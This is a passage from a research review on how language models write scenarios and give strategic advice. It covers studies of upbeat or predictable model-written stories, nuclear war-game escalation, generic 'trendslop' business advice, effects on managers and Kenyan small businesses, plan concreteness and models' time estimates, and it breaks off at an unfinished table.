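The two patterns that end badly are a steady fall, and a fall followed by a recovery and a final fall. Together they made up 24% of the human synopses but only 3% of GPT-4's. A steady rise accounted for 4% of the human synopses and 13% of GPT-4's. In more than half of GPT-4's stories, the hero gets into trouble and then out of it. This was also the most common pattern in the human stories, so GPT-4 exaggerated a preference that film-makers already have.

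GPT-4 also introduced the major setback and the climax earlier than the human writers did, and tended to resolve them quickly. Tian and colleagues found that its main characters had more positive and less intense emotions than the human writers' characters, and that the gap widened in the second half of the story. This emotion result is weaker than the classification of endings, because GPT-4 itself chose the adjectives for the characters' feelings, which a standard word list then converted into scores.

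GPT-4 is now an old model, but researchers have observed similar positivity in others. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites research in which ChatGPT and Gemini wrote stories about immigrants without citizenship. The stories defaulted to an upbeat hero's journey towards economic success and played down trauma and irregular status. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that models are also more positive than people in simulated conversations.

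For recent models, the most careful measurements concern how predictable an ending is, not how happy. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, introduce a measure called 100-Endings. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the story up to a certain sentence and writes 100 possible endings.
2. A second model compares each ending with what actually happens in the rest of the story.
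3. The score is the share of endings that don't match. If 85 of the 100 are wrong, the score is 0.85.
4. The procedure repeats after each sentence, from 10% to 99% of the way through, and the scores are averaged.

Sui and colleagues applied it to short stories from *The New Yorker*, two collections by amateurs, and stories by the ten models that ranked highest on a creative-writing benchmark.

| Stories | Average score | Score in the last fifth of the story |
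| --- | --- | --- |
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten top-ranked models | 0.630 | 0.215 |

In the last fifth of each story, nearly four in five guesses about the models' stories were right, compared with two in five for *The New Yorker*'s. The benchmark's scores had not reflected this. Its judge, another language model, scored GPT-5.2 at 83.8 and the *New Yorker* stories at 78.6.

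A low score on 100-Endings is not evidence of positivity bias, because a story that slides steadily towards disaster would also be easy to guess. The guesser is itself a language model, so it may find other models' stories easy to predict because it would have written something similar. Sui and colleagues checked the measure against five expert readers, whose ratings of tension mostly agreed with it (rank correlation of 0.66), but the readers rated only six stories.

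D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, examined how similar model-written stories are, which matters for anyone who wants a varied set of scenarios. They took 44 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, along with stories forum members had written for them, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. An annotator, usually automated, read a reference story and decided which of two other stories had the more similar narrative.

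When a model had written the reference and one of the two candidates, its candidate was more similar to the reference 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When people had written the reference and one candidate, the human candidate was more similar only 31% of the time, so a person's story typically had more in common with a model's than with another person's. D K and Hatzel tried to make the models' stories more varied by telling the models what to avoid and by raising the sampling temperature, but neither helped much. Four scenarios from one model may therefore differ less than four from different people, even if the model is told to vary them.

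For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of the American ones, a woman returns from the city to her small home town and finds it in trouble, such as residents moving away, a drought, or a developer's plan to tear down historic buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. Stories for other countries had different settings but largely the same plot, with real-world conflicts sanitised.

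It's unclear how a festival would relieve a drought, just as it was unclear how "digital innovation" would produce growth in the hospital's upbeat plan in the first section. But Rettberg and Wigers used one short prompt and one small model, without a matched set of human stories, so their results show what that model writes by default but not how much that differs from what people would write.

Defaults also differ between models. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) had six models plan a story by choosing 20 elements from a list of 200, doing this 160 times for each type of instruction. With basic instructions, any two of GPT-5's plans shared about nine elements, compared with about three for Alibaba's Qwen and two for random choice.

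Jung and colleagues did not measure how happy the stories were, but in a further test they told GPT-5 to plan as either a hopeful writer or a cynical one. It chose noticeably different elements in the two roles and was about equally consistent in both, so it can plan bleak stories on request as reliably as hopeful ones. The consistency scores alone can't show which set its basic plans resemble more, but comparing those plans with both sets would be a simple test of its default.

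### How much of this applies to planning?

The findings about fiction apply best when the user leaves the ending to the model. If the hospital director asks only for a story about a nurse's working day in 2035, the film results suggest that it will end well. If she specifies that half the nurses have left and the surgical unit has closed, the model has much less room to write a cheerful story. The managers in Borås had similarly decided most of the content before ChatGPT started writing.

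Some faults in fiction are not faults in a scenario. Readers of fiction want suspense, but a planner may need to prepare for something predictable, such as a continuing shortage of nurses. A lack of unhappy endings, however, matters more in scenarios than in fiction, because a hospital director who sees only futures in which the hospital recovers has no reason to plan for closure.

The format may matter too. *Prompt Sentiment* found the strongest effects in creative writing and the opposite effect in finance, so a scenario written as a financial report might be less optimistic than a short story about the same hospital. But Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, found that GPT-4's forecasts were also overly positive, so its happy endings are less likely to have been only a storytelling convention.

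### Models that choose or describe bad outcomes

War games seem to show the opposite of positivity bias. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used at least battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

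These results show that models don't always steer towards a pleasant outcome. They are less clear evidence of pessimism, because a leader who expects the other side to back down has a reason to escalate. GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. In games with a deadline, the models noticed signs of danger but still predicted restraint. In the final turn of one game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to mobilise conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. The games also encouraged toughness, because each had a winner and in some a player that backed down could lose its allies.

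Models were more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked them for single decisions. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and eight models recommended one of five responses to each, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, and nearly all of these recommended only a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%).

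Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which older models were sometimes more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But in all these studies the models chose actions in a conflict that somebody else had set up, so none of them shows what kind of future a model would describe if a user simply asked for one.

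The most direct evidence that models' default outlook is gloomy comes from a questionnaire. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whether the world is good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (rather than mechanical and indifferent). On average, the models scored lower than a sample of 5,171 adults on all four. Opus 5 was close to the human average on the first three.

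Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with its chat version. The base version's ratings of the world as good, safe and alive were within the human range, while the chat version scored lower on all three. If post-training simply made models more cheerful, the chat version would have scored higher. This is only one pair, though, and a model could rate the world as dangerous on a questionnaire and still give every story it writes for users a happy ending. In a second survey, all eight models took an optimistic view of whether life is worth living.

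### Where a tilt would distort a policy judgement

A happy ending does the most harm when someone treats it as evidence. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GPT-4 to estimate how well Article 50 of the EU's AI Act might work. Article 50 sets transparency rules, such as labelling AI-generated content. They started from an existing list of 50 harms that generative AI could do to news and public information. For each harm, GPT-4 wrote three short stories set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the text of Article 50 and had it rewrite each story as if the law were in force.

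After discarding harms that GPT-4 had not depicted properly, Barnett and colleagues had 117 pairs of stories. They recruited 234 people in the United States, and six people rated each pair without expert guidance. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average severity of the harm was 3.66 in the original stories and 0.38 lower in the rewritten ones. The raters also thought the harm would affect fewer people in the rewritten stories.

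The size of the drop depends on what GPT-4 imagined the law would do. In one original story, a false scandal written by an AI forces a political candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the article has a label, and all the readers pay attention to a fact-check. The law can require the label, but GPT-4 assumed that readers would pay attention. In another story, a reader called Mary is stuck in a partisan echo chamber until the labels prompt her to look for opposing views. That story's severity rating fell by two points. Real readers might ignore the labels, and then the law would achieve much less.

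If GPT-4 tends to write stories in which problems get solved, the raters would overestimate the law's effect even if they judged every story perfectly. Their plausibility ratings wouldn't reveal this error, because on average they found the rewritten stories almost exactly as plausible as the originals (a difference of 0.03). A better check would be to have GPT-4 rewrite the same stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on fishing quotas, as a placebo. Any fall in severity would then come from the rewriting itself.

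There is some evidence against a uniform positive tilt. In GPT-4's scenarios, the law did not significantly reduce the severity of harms to education, security or social cohesion, and media fatigue became slightly more severe, perhaps because labels give people more to read. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a way to brainstorm and to decide which policies deserve a proper trial, and they leave the effect of the model's biases to future work.

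A separate problem is that GPT-4 failed to depict some harms. When Barnett and colleagues asked for stories about physical harm, it wrote about anxiety and paranoia every time. It also failed to produce adequate stories about discrimination, possibly because of content moderation. Both were among the 11 harms the researchers had to drop, so the raters never considered whether the law would help people who suffer them.

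## How generic is strategic advice from models, and what happens when managers use it?

When a model has to choose between two broad strategies, it tends to make the same choice for very different companies. The main evidence is a March 2026 study of seven models, whose authors call the pattern "trendslop". The study doesn't show that the choices were wrong, and in other experiments models judged business ideas about as well as investors, or better. Few experiments have followed what managers do with the advice. In one, executives' forecasts of a share price became more optimistic and less accurate after they consulted ChatGPT. In another, an AI adviser had no clear average effect on small businesses in Kenya, but it seems to have helped the stronger ones and harmed the weaker ones.

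### The trendslop study

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, a Harvard Business Review article, tested models on seven choices that companies commonly face:

- **Exploration or exploitation:** look for new business, or get more out of the existing one.
- **Centralisation or decentralisation:** decide at headquarters, or let local units decide.
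- **Short term or long term:** put results this year first, or results in ten years.
- **Competition or collaboration:** fight rivals, or work with them.
- **Radical or incremental:** change a lot at once, or a little at a time.
- **Differentiation or commodification:** sell something distinctive, or a standard product at a low price.
- **Automation or augmentation:** use technology to replace people's work, or to help people do it.

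The researchers tested models including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They ran 15,000 simulations, according to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). They varied the company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate, and how they asked the question, sometimes leaving it open and sometimes asking for pros and cons. They reasoned that models working from the details of each case would make different choices from case to case.

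Language models mostly gave companies similar strategic advice in a study summarised by the University of Duisburg-Essen. *AI Strategy Consulting*, the summary, reports that almost all the models recommended differentiation, and that they nearly always recommended augmentation over automation. They also favoured the long term over the short term. The models differed much only on exploration and exploitation, with ChatGPT leaning towards exploration and others towards exploitation.

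Neither better prompts nor more information about the company changed the choices much. AI Marketing Insights' *Weekly AI Marketing Brief*, a newsletter and therefore a weak source, says that detailed context shifted the recommendations by only about 11%. No technical paper on the study appears to have been published, which makes such figures hard to interpret. Their meaning depends partly on whether the extra details should have changed a strategist's mind.

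When the models were free to avoid the choice, they often recommended both options, a pattern the researchers call the hybrid trap. Suppose the hospital director asks whether to build a specialist centre for difficult joint replacements or to offer routine ones at the lowest price in the region. A model might tell her to do both, which leaves the strategic choice unmade. The specialist centre needs surgeons with rare skills and time for long operations, while the low price depends on doing the same simple operation many times a day. A hospital that can afford only one of these could end up doing neither well.

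For other pairs, doing both makes sense. The same hospital could automate its appointment reminders and give its radiologists software that flags suspicious scans, which is automation in one department and augmentation in another. Even with the joint replacements, the director could start with the routine operations and use the income to open the specialist centre in three years. So a hybrid answer is flawed when it leaves out how to divide the money and people, or what to do first. A simple count of hybrid answers would count evasive advice together with good advice.

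### Is the same advice bad advice?

A model's consistent preference for one option is an error only if the other option was better for some of the companies. The trendslop study compares a model's answers across companies, so it measures how much the answers vary, not whether they are right.

If 80 of 100 companies would do better to differentiate and 20 to compete on price, a model that recommends differentiation to all of them is right 80 times. A model that recommends differentiation to 80 companies chosen at random, and competing on price to the other 20, would be right 68 times on average (64 of the companies that should differentiate and four of the others). The second model's advice is more varied but worse, because varied advice is valuable only if it follows the relevant differences between companies.

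The 11% figure for added context needs the same caution. A shift of about that size could be right if the extra details should have reversed the decision for one company in ten, but if they should have reversed it for half, the models made little use of the added context.

The preference for the long term is the easiest of the findings to test. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary, it persists even where short-term measures may be critical for survival. A company that will run out of cash in two months has to deal with that first, so a model that recommends a ten-year investment programme instead has made a mistake. Researchers could write several dozen pairs of cases like this, have experienced strategists agree beforehand that the two companies in each pair should do opposite things, and count how often a model gets both right. A model that always gives the same advice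 would fail every pair, even if that advice is good on average.

Consultants also rarely have to choose between two abstract nouns. Before recommending "differentiation" or "commodification" to a company, a consultant would want to know what its rivals charge and how much money it has. A model without that information has to fall back on a default. That default may not carry over to a full plan, since a model that picks differentiation in the abstract might still tell a discount supermarket to cut its costs. But one-word answers could also understate the problem. Romasanta and colleagues warn that advice can sound tailored while steering a company towards the usual trends, and this would be harder to notice in a long plan full of the company's own details than in a one-word answer.

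*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* compares the models to a junior consultant or a recent business-school graduate. On her university's website, Levina describes this as "parroting what's popular rather than what's right for a particular situation". The comparison could be tested by giving junior consultants the same questions. If they also chose differentiation nearly every time, the models would have learned a habit of the profession, and a company wouldn't avoid it by hiring a person.

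The researchers' explanation is that models favour words with pleasant associations. In current business writing, "augmentation" and "collaboration" sound progressive, while "commodification" and "hierarchy" sound bad. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately from other explanations. Models may instead be repeating an argument, learned from thousands of management texts, that differentiation is usually more profitable. Renaming the options could separate these two explanations. For example, "cost leadership" describes much the same strategy as "commodification" but sounds far better. If a model switched to that option when the name changed, the word would be responsible, whereas if it still chose differentiation, the cause would more likely be what it had learned about strategy.

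Even if most companies should differentiate themselves, telling them to do so is of little use by itself. If a model gives that advice to four hospitals in the same region, none of them learns how to follow it. Models may find it easier to recommend differentiation than to work out how a company can achieve it. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) summarises recent tests in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to give a company a distinctive position, to respond to competitors and to adapt as conditions changed.

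### When context changes the advice

Some research suggests that models don't give everyone the same answer. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that models' answers about sustainability depended strongly on the organisational culture described in the prompt. Answers also differed between models, so companies using different models could get fundamentally different recommendations about whose interests to put first.

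The kind of context may explain the contrast with trendslop. Describing a company's culture to a model comes close to telling it which answer would be welcome, whereas saying that the company is a start-up gives it facts to reason from but no obvious answer. The sustainability paper warns that companies may receive advice that fits their existing cultural biases and mistake it for an objective assessment. For example, a model might tell a hospital known for cutting costs to cut more, which would be bad advice even though it was specific to that hospital.

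*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) found that models' decisions can depend on things that should not matter. It tested them for escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep putting money into a failing project because one has already spent so much on it. In two studies with a combined sample of 4,000, models that decided alone mostly weighed costs and benefits sensibly and showed little of this tendency. When several models deliberated as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when some had a higher rank than others. In a further study, models under both organisational and personal pressure gave an average of 68.95% of the money to failing divisions.

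Context therefore had a very large and mostly harmful effect in these experiments. A director wants advice to change with the hospital's finances, but not with who else is in the meeting. Studies that report one figure for the effect of "context" can't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

### Models compared with investors

The order in which a question lists the options is irrelevant to which one is best, but it badly affected older models' choices. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two business models, descriptions of how a company would make money, was more likely to succeed. They used 60 that AI had generated and 60 that people had submitted to a competition, and presented each pair in both orders. An adviser who considered only the content would pick the same business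 model both times, while one who flipped a coin would do so half the time.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent model on the AI-generated set, at 80.9%, while Claude 2 reached only 42.2% with one of the prompts. On the competition entries, GPT-3.5's consistency fell as low as 29.9%, meaning that it reversed its verdict in about seven in ten pairs when the order changed, more often than if it had chosen at random.

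Pooling many answers helped a good deal, though a manager who asks a chatbot only once doesn't get this benefit. When Doshi and colleagues combined answers from different models, prompts and assumed roles (such as founder or investor), the result had a correlation of about 0.67 with the judgements of human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But the pooled answers and the experts' judgements produced the same winner in only five of ten industries in the AI-generated set and four of ten in the other set.

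*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found similar agreement between GPT-3.5 and professional investors. Three to five investors had scored each of 138 business plans from a start-up competition, and GPT-3.5 scored the same plans by the same criteria. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average.

On a related measure of agreement, Csaszar and colleagues report 0.51 between GPT-3.5's average and the investors' average, but only 0.25 between individual investors. This comparison overstates the model's performance because averages contain less noise than individual scores. With about four investors per plan, the standard formula for averaging implies that two separate panels of four would agree at about 0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore agreed with the investors roughly as well as a second panel would have, which is still impressive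 for a model from 2023. It agreed with them most on a plan's finances (0.57) and least on how innovative the plan was (0.21), the criterion most relevant to concerns about generic advice.

The same researchers also had GPT-3.5 write plans. They chose five successful and five unsuccessful applications to a European accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups money and mentoring. GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers. The researchers corrected the spelling and grammar of the originals so that errors wouldn't affect the comparison. Then 250 people with investment experience each read one version of each of the ten plans, without knowing who had written it.

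Evaluators rated GPT-3.5's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' versions. They recommended accepting 57% of the entrepreneurs' versions, and the rate for GPT-3.5's was 5 percentage points higher. The whole advantage in ratings came from applications that the accelerator had rejected, where evaluators rated the model's versions 0.29 standard deviations higher. For applications that the accelerator had accepted, they rated the two versions about equally.

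The ratings don't show whether a plan was specific to one company, because each rater saw only one answer to each problem. If GPT-3.5 would have suggested the same marketing campaign to a hundred other start-ups, the raters would probably not have noticed. Nobody carried out the plans either, so a persuasive plan would have scored well whether or not it would have worked. The experiment does show that investors didn't find the model's plans noticeably worse than real founders' plans, which are a fair standard for judging complaints about the quality of the model's.

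Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) compared predictions with actual outcomes in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. In the autumn of 2025, they selected 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for new products in advance. Models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most. The models compared every pair in both orders. The same comparisons were shared among 346 managers, who did about three each, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without access to technology.

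| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order, so the managers and the weakest investor did little better than chance. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor might be luck (p = 0.063), and the paper elsewhere gives that investor's accuracy as roughly 60%. The managers look much better on another measure, because their five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites. They recognised the big successes but put the mediocre projects in the wrong order. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test for the models on 26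 other projects, the correlations were slightly lower, but the strongest models were largely the same.

GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which may have given the models an advantage. Predicting what the public will pay for is only a small part of strategy, and Csaszar and colleagues point out that the task involved no competitors reacting to a decision and no organisation that had to carry it out.

Still, ranking 30 unfamiliar projects this well requires using the differences between them. An inability to tell companies apart is therefore a less likely explanation for models' uniform advice. Models may be better at comparing two detailed proposals than at choosing between two general principles. If so, a director could ask a model to compare the hospital's actual options.

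### What managers do with the advice

Models can influence a decision before anyone has proposed a strategy. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, an INSEAD working paper, reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students that tested what happens when a model helps people define a problem as well as solve it. Students who had a model's help came up with more alternatives but showed less strategic focus. This resembles the hybrid trap, since a longer list of options can also delay the choice between them.

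An experiment with about 300 managers and executives provides more direct evidence that a model can make managers too optimistic. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) described it in *Research*, an article for Harvard Business Review. Each participant looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

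Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that two groups of executives started with similar expectations. Those who consulted ChatGPT then raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate.

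The shifts in the forecasts are stronger evidence than the change in accuracy. Hundreds of people made forecasts, but all of them were about one share in one month, so accuracy was measured against a single outcome. If Nvidia's share price had risen sharply that month, the same extra $5.11 could have made ChatGPT's users the more accurate group. To find out whether consulting a model generally makes forecasts worse, researchers would need to test forecasts for many companies over many months, including some in which prices rose more than anyone expected.

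The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without ChatGPT or discussion, so the $7.31 gap between the groups combines the effects of both. The discussions clearly had an effect, and Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that people moderate their views in company because they don't want to look naive. One of their explanations for ChatGPT's effect is that it extrapolated from Nvidia's rise. GPT-4o's forecasts of stock returns likewise put too much weight on recent gains. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no live market data, which current assistants can usually look up.

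The researchers also concluded that ChatGPT made people overconfident, because its users became more likely to give forecasts with decimals. This is weak evidence, since people can copy a figure such as $141.50 from the screen without becoming more certain. The researchers could have measured confidence directly by asking participants for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the price.

### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

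*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with small businesses in Kenya, including food sellers, farms and car washes. The researchers report in MIT Sloan Management Review that they recruited 640 owners and ran the trial from May to November 2023. Half of the owners, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4-based business adviser for help through WhatsApp. Unlike executives making forecasts in an experiment, these owners could lose money by following bad advice. Four in five participants had never used generative AI.

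The journal article on the trial, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But the effect was more than 0.20 standard deviations lower for owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start than for those whose businesses had been doing well. The weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse than they would have done without the adviser, while the stronger ones may have gained over 15%.

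The result can't be explained by the fact that businesses doing badly tend to recover somewhat and those doing well tend to slip back. That would have happened equally to owners without the adviser, and it would push the two groups in the opposite direction from the one the researchers found. The main uncertainty is the size of each effect. The evidence that the groups differed is firmer than the evidence for either figure alone, which is why the article says only that the stronger businesses "may have benefited".

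The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to which advice the owners followed. Columbia Business School, where the researcher David Holtz explained the results, says weaker owners were more likely to take up generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. These could raise costs or reduce revenue without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners more often chose suggestions that suited their circumstances.

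Generic advice, such as cutting prices, can do harm even if it is often right. Suppose a car wash charges $5 and spends $3 on each car, for a profit of $2. If it lowers the price to $4, it makes only $1 per car and has to wash twice as many cars to earn the same profit. That might work beside a busy road where drivers compare prices. But if the car wash is struggling because its water supply fails every afternoon, the owner can't serve the extra customers and loses half the profit on the ones who still come. The model's advice won't take the water supply into account unless the owner thinks to mention it.

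This account would explain why the trendslop result might matter more to some managers than to others. An experienced director can discard the standard advice and keep the two useful suggestions, so she loses a few minutes to a generic list. A manager who can't tell which suggestions are useful may carry out the standard advice first, because it is familiar and easy to start on.

But the explanation is less certain than the split itself. The researchers randomly assigned access to the adviser, not the advice that owners followed, and weaker owners may differ in other ways, such as having less cash to survive a failed experiment. The team has also changed its view. In a February 2024 draft, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) attributed the split to weaker owners seeking help with harder tasks, but the published article says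 that differences in the questions don't appear to explain it.

No replication of the Kenyan experiment appears to have been published, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. A new trial could test whether generic advice is what hurt the weaker businesses. It would randomly assign some owners to receive the model's standard suggestions and others to receive suggestions only after answering its questions about their costs, customers and recent problems. If the explanation is right, the weaker businesses should benefit most from the questions.

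## How concrete are the plans and risk assessments?

Nobody appears to have counted how often model-written strategic plans name a responsible person, a deadline or a budget. The closest evidence comes from research proposals. A model's proposals needed about as many changes as researchers' own, but the ratings of the model's proposals fell much further once people had carried them out. Researchers have studied risk assessments more directly. In two experiments from 2026, models named plausible and often serious risks, but some would have applied to almost any product, and in one experiment the models missed a whole class of risk that appears in records of real incidents.

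### A checklist for concreteness

A plan is concrete if somebody could check whether people are following it and whether it is working. That takes six parts:

- who acts
- what they do
- by when
- with what resources
- what would trigger a change of course
- what observation would show the plan failing

A trigger comes with an alternative, such as "if the builder is a month late, rent a temporary ward". A plan can name a sign of failure, meaning a result that would count as failure, even if nobody yet knows what to do about it.

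Here are two invented paragraphs about the hospital's shortage of nurses. The first is vague:

> The director of nursing should lead a comprehensive effort to strengthen the workforce, with investment in recruitment, wellbeing and professional development. Regular monitoring will allow the hospital to adapt as circumstances change.

The second is specific:

> By 1 March 2027, the director of nursing will offer each of the 40 night nurses $6,000 to stay until the end of the year, using $240,000 from the budget for agency staff. If more than five have resigned by 30 June, she will switch the night wards from twelve-hour to eight-hour shifts. The plan has failed if agency nurses still cover more than a tenth of night shifts in December.

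| Part | Vague paragraph | Specific paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts? | Director of nursing: 1 | Director of nursing: 1 |
| What do they do? | "Lead a comprehensive effort": 0 | Offer 40 nurses a bonus for staying: 1 |
| By when? | No date: 0 | 1 March 2027: 1 |
| With what resources? | "Investment", but no amount: 0 | $240,000 from the agency budget: 1 |
| What would trigger a change? | "As circumstances change": 0 | More than five resignations by 30 June: 1 |
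| What would show failure? | Nothing: 0 | Agency nurses on over a tenth of December's night shifts: 1 |
| **Total** | **1 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

"Regular monitoring" scores zero because the paragraph doesn't specify what the hospital would monitor or which figure would be cause for concern. In a longer plan, each action needs its own score. Otherwise, a plan with one well-specified action and ten vague ones could still score well.

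The checklist doesn't measure whether a plan is good. A bonus of $6,000 may be far too small to retain anyone, and a model can invent a figure as easily as it can write a vague word like "investment". Developers who want to reward concreteness in training face the same problem.

Existing tests of model-written plans leave out some parts of a plan. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark for AI research plans, covers methods, experiments and resources, but excludes timelines, logistics and human expertise because a language model can't easily determine them. This is reasonable for a research benchmark, but a hospital's plan depends on all three.

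### What happened when people carried out a model's ideas

The investors in the previous section rated GPT-3.5's business plans slightly above the entrepreneurs' own, but nobody put the plans into practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research ideas in practice. They used 24 ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts, mostly about new ways of prompting language models. All the ideas were supposed to be feasible within three months, and reviewers had already rated the written versions.

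Si and colleagues then assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas and wrote short papers about the results. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the finished projects from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
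| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The difference is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent, but this overstates the evidence because four or five reviewers read the same paper. So the experiment shows that the model's ideas no longer scored higher than the experts' ideas, but it doesn't show that they were worse.

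Vagueness doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers made an average of 3.1 changes to each of the model's ideas and 2.9 to each of the experts', nearly all to the details of the experiments. They changed or filled in prompt wording seven times for the model's 24 ideas and 13 times for the experts' 19. Only one idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method, and Si and colleagues dropped that project.

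The model was worse at judging what the work would cost. Six of its ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to assess large numbers of outputs. The researchers replaced these people with automatic grading to save time and money. None of the experts' ideas needed this change. One of the model's proposals described the native speakers' role concretely, and a reviewer thought that this step could make the proposal a major contribution. But the step was too expensive, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for lacking human evaluation.

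However, ratings of the model's ideas still fell further when Si and colleagues left out those six. A bigger factor was probably that reviewers at first had only a description to judge, and some explicitly assumed that the method would work. Once there were results, reviewers marked projects down for weak performance, missing comparisons and high running costs. Ratings before and after the projects were carried out had little relation, and the model's ideas that were rated more exciting tended to become projects that were rated less exciting.

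A hospital director reading a persuasive plan is in the same position as the first reviewers. The comparison has limits, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model and prompting research is a narrow field. The researchers also had to keep the core method even if it was going badly, but a director could abandon a failing plan after two months.

### Estimates of time and resources

Research on the planning fallacy found that people's plans usually run late, but some models overestimate how long their own work will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or a summary, and then timed them. The paper reports that models overestimate by 4 to 7 times, but this applies only to the two leading models tested. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's were 3.6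 times. The other two, both small open models, typically guessed too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time.

According to Garikaparthi, models have learned from text how long people take over such tasks but have no information about their own speed, so they predict minutes for work that takes seconds. Their estimates after finishing a task were also unreliable. In a test with longer tasks, GPT-4o's estimate was 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

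Newer models still overestimate, but by less. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three models as agents that could use tools and work through many steps. The 222 tasks included programming, office work and research. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, then did the task in a separate run with no time limit.

| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Typical error in either direction |
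| --- | --- | --- | --- |
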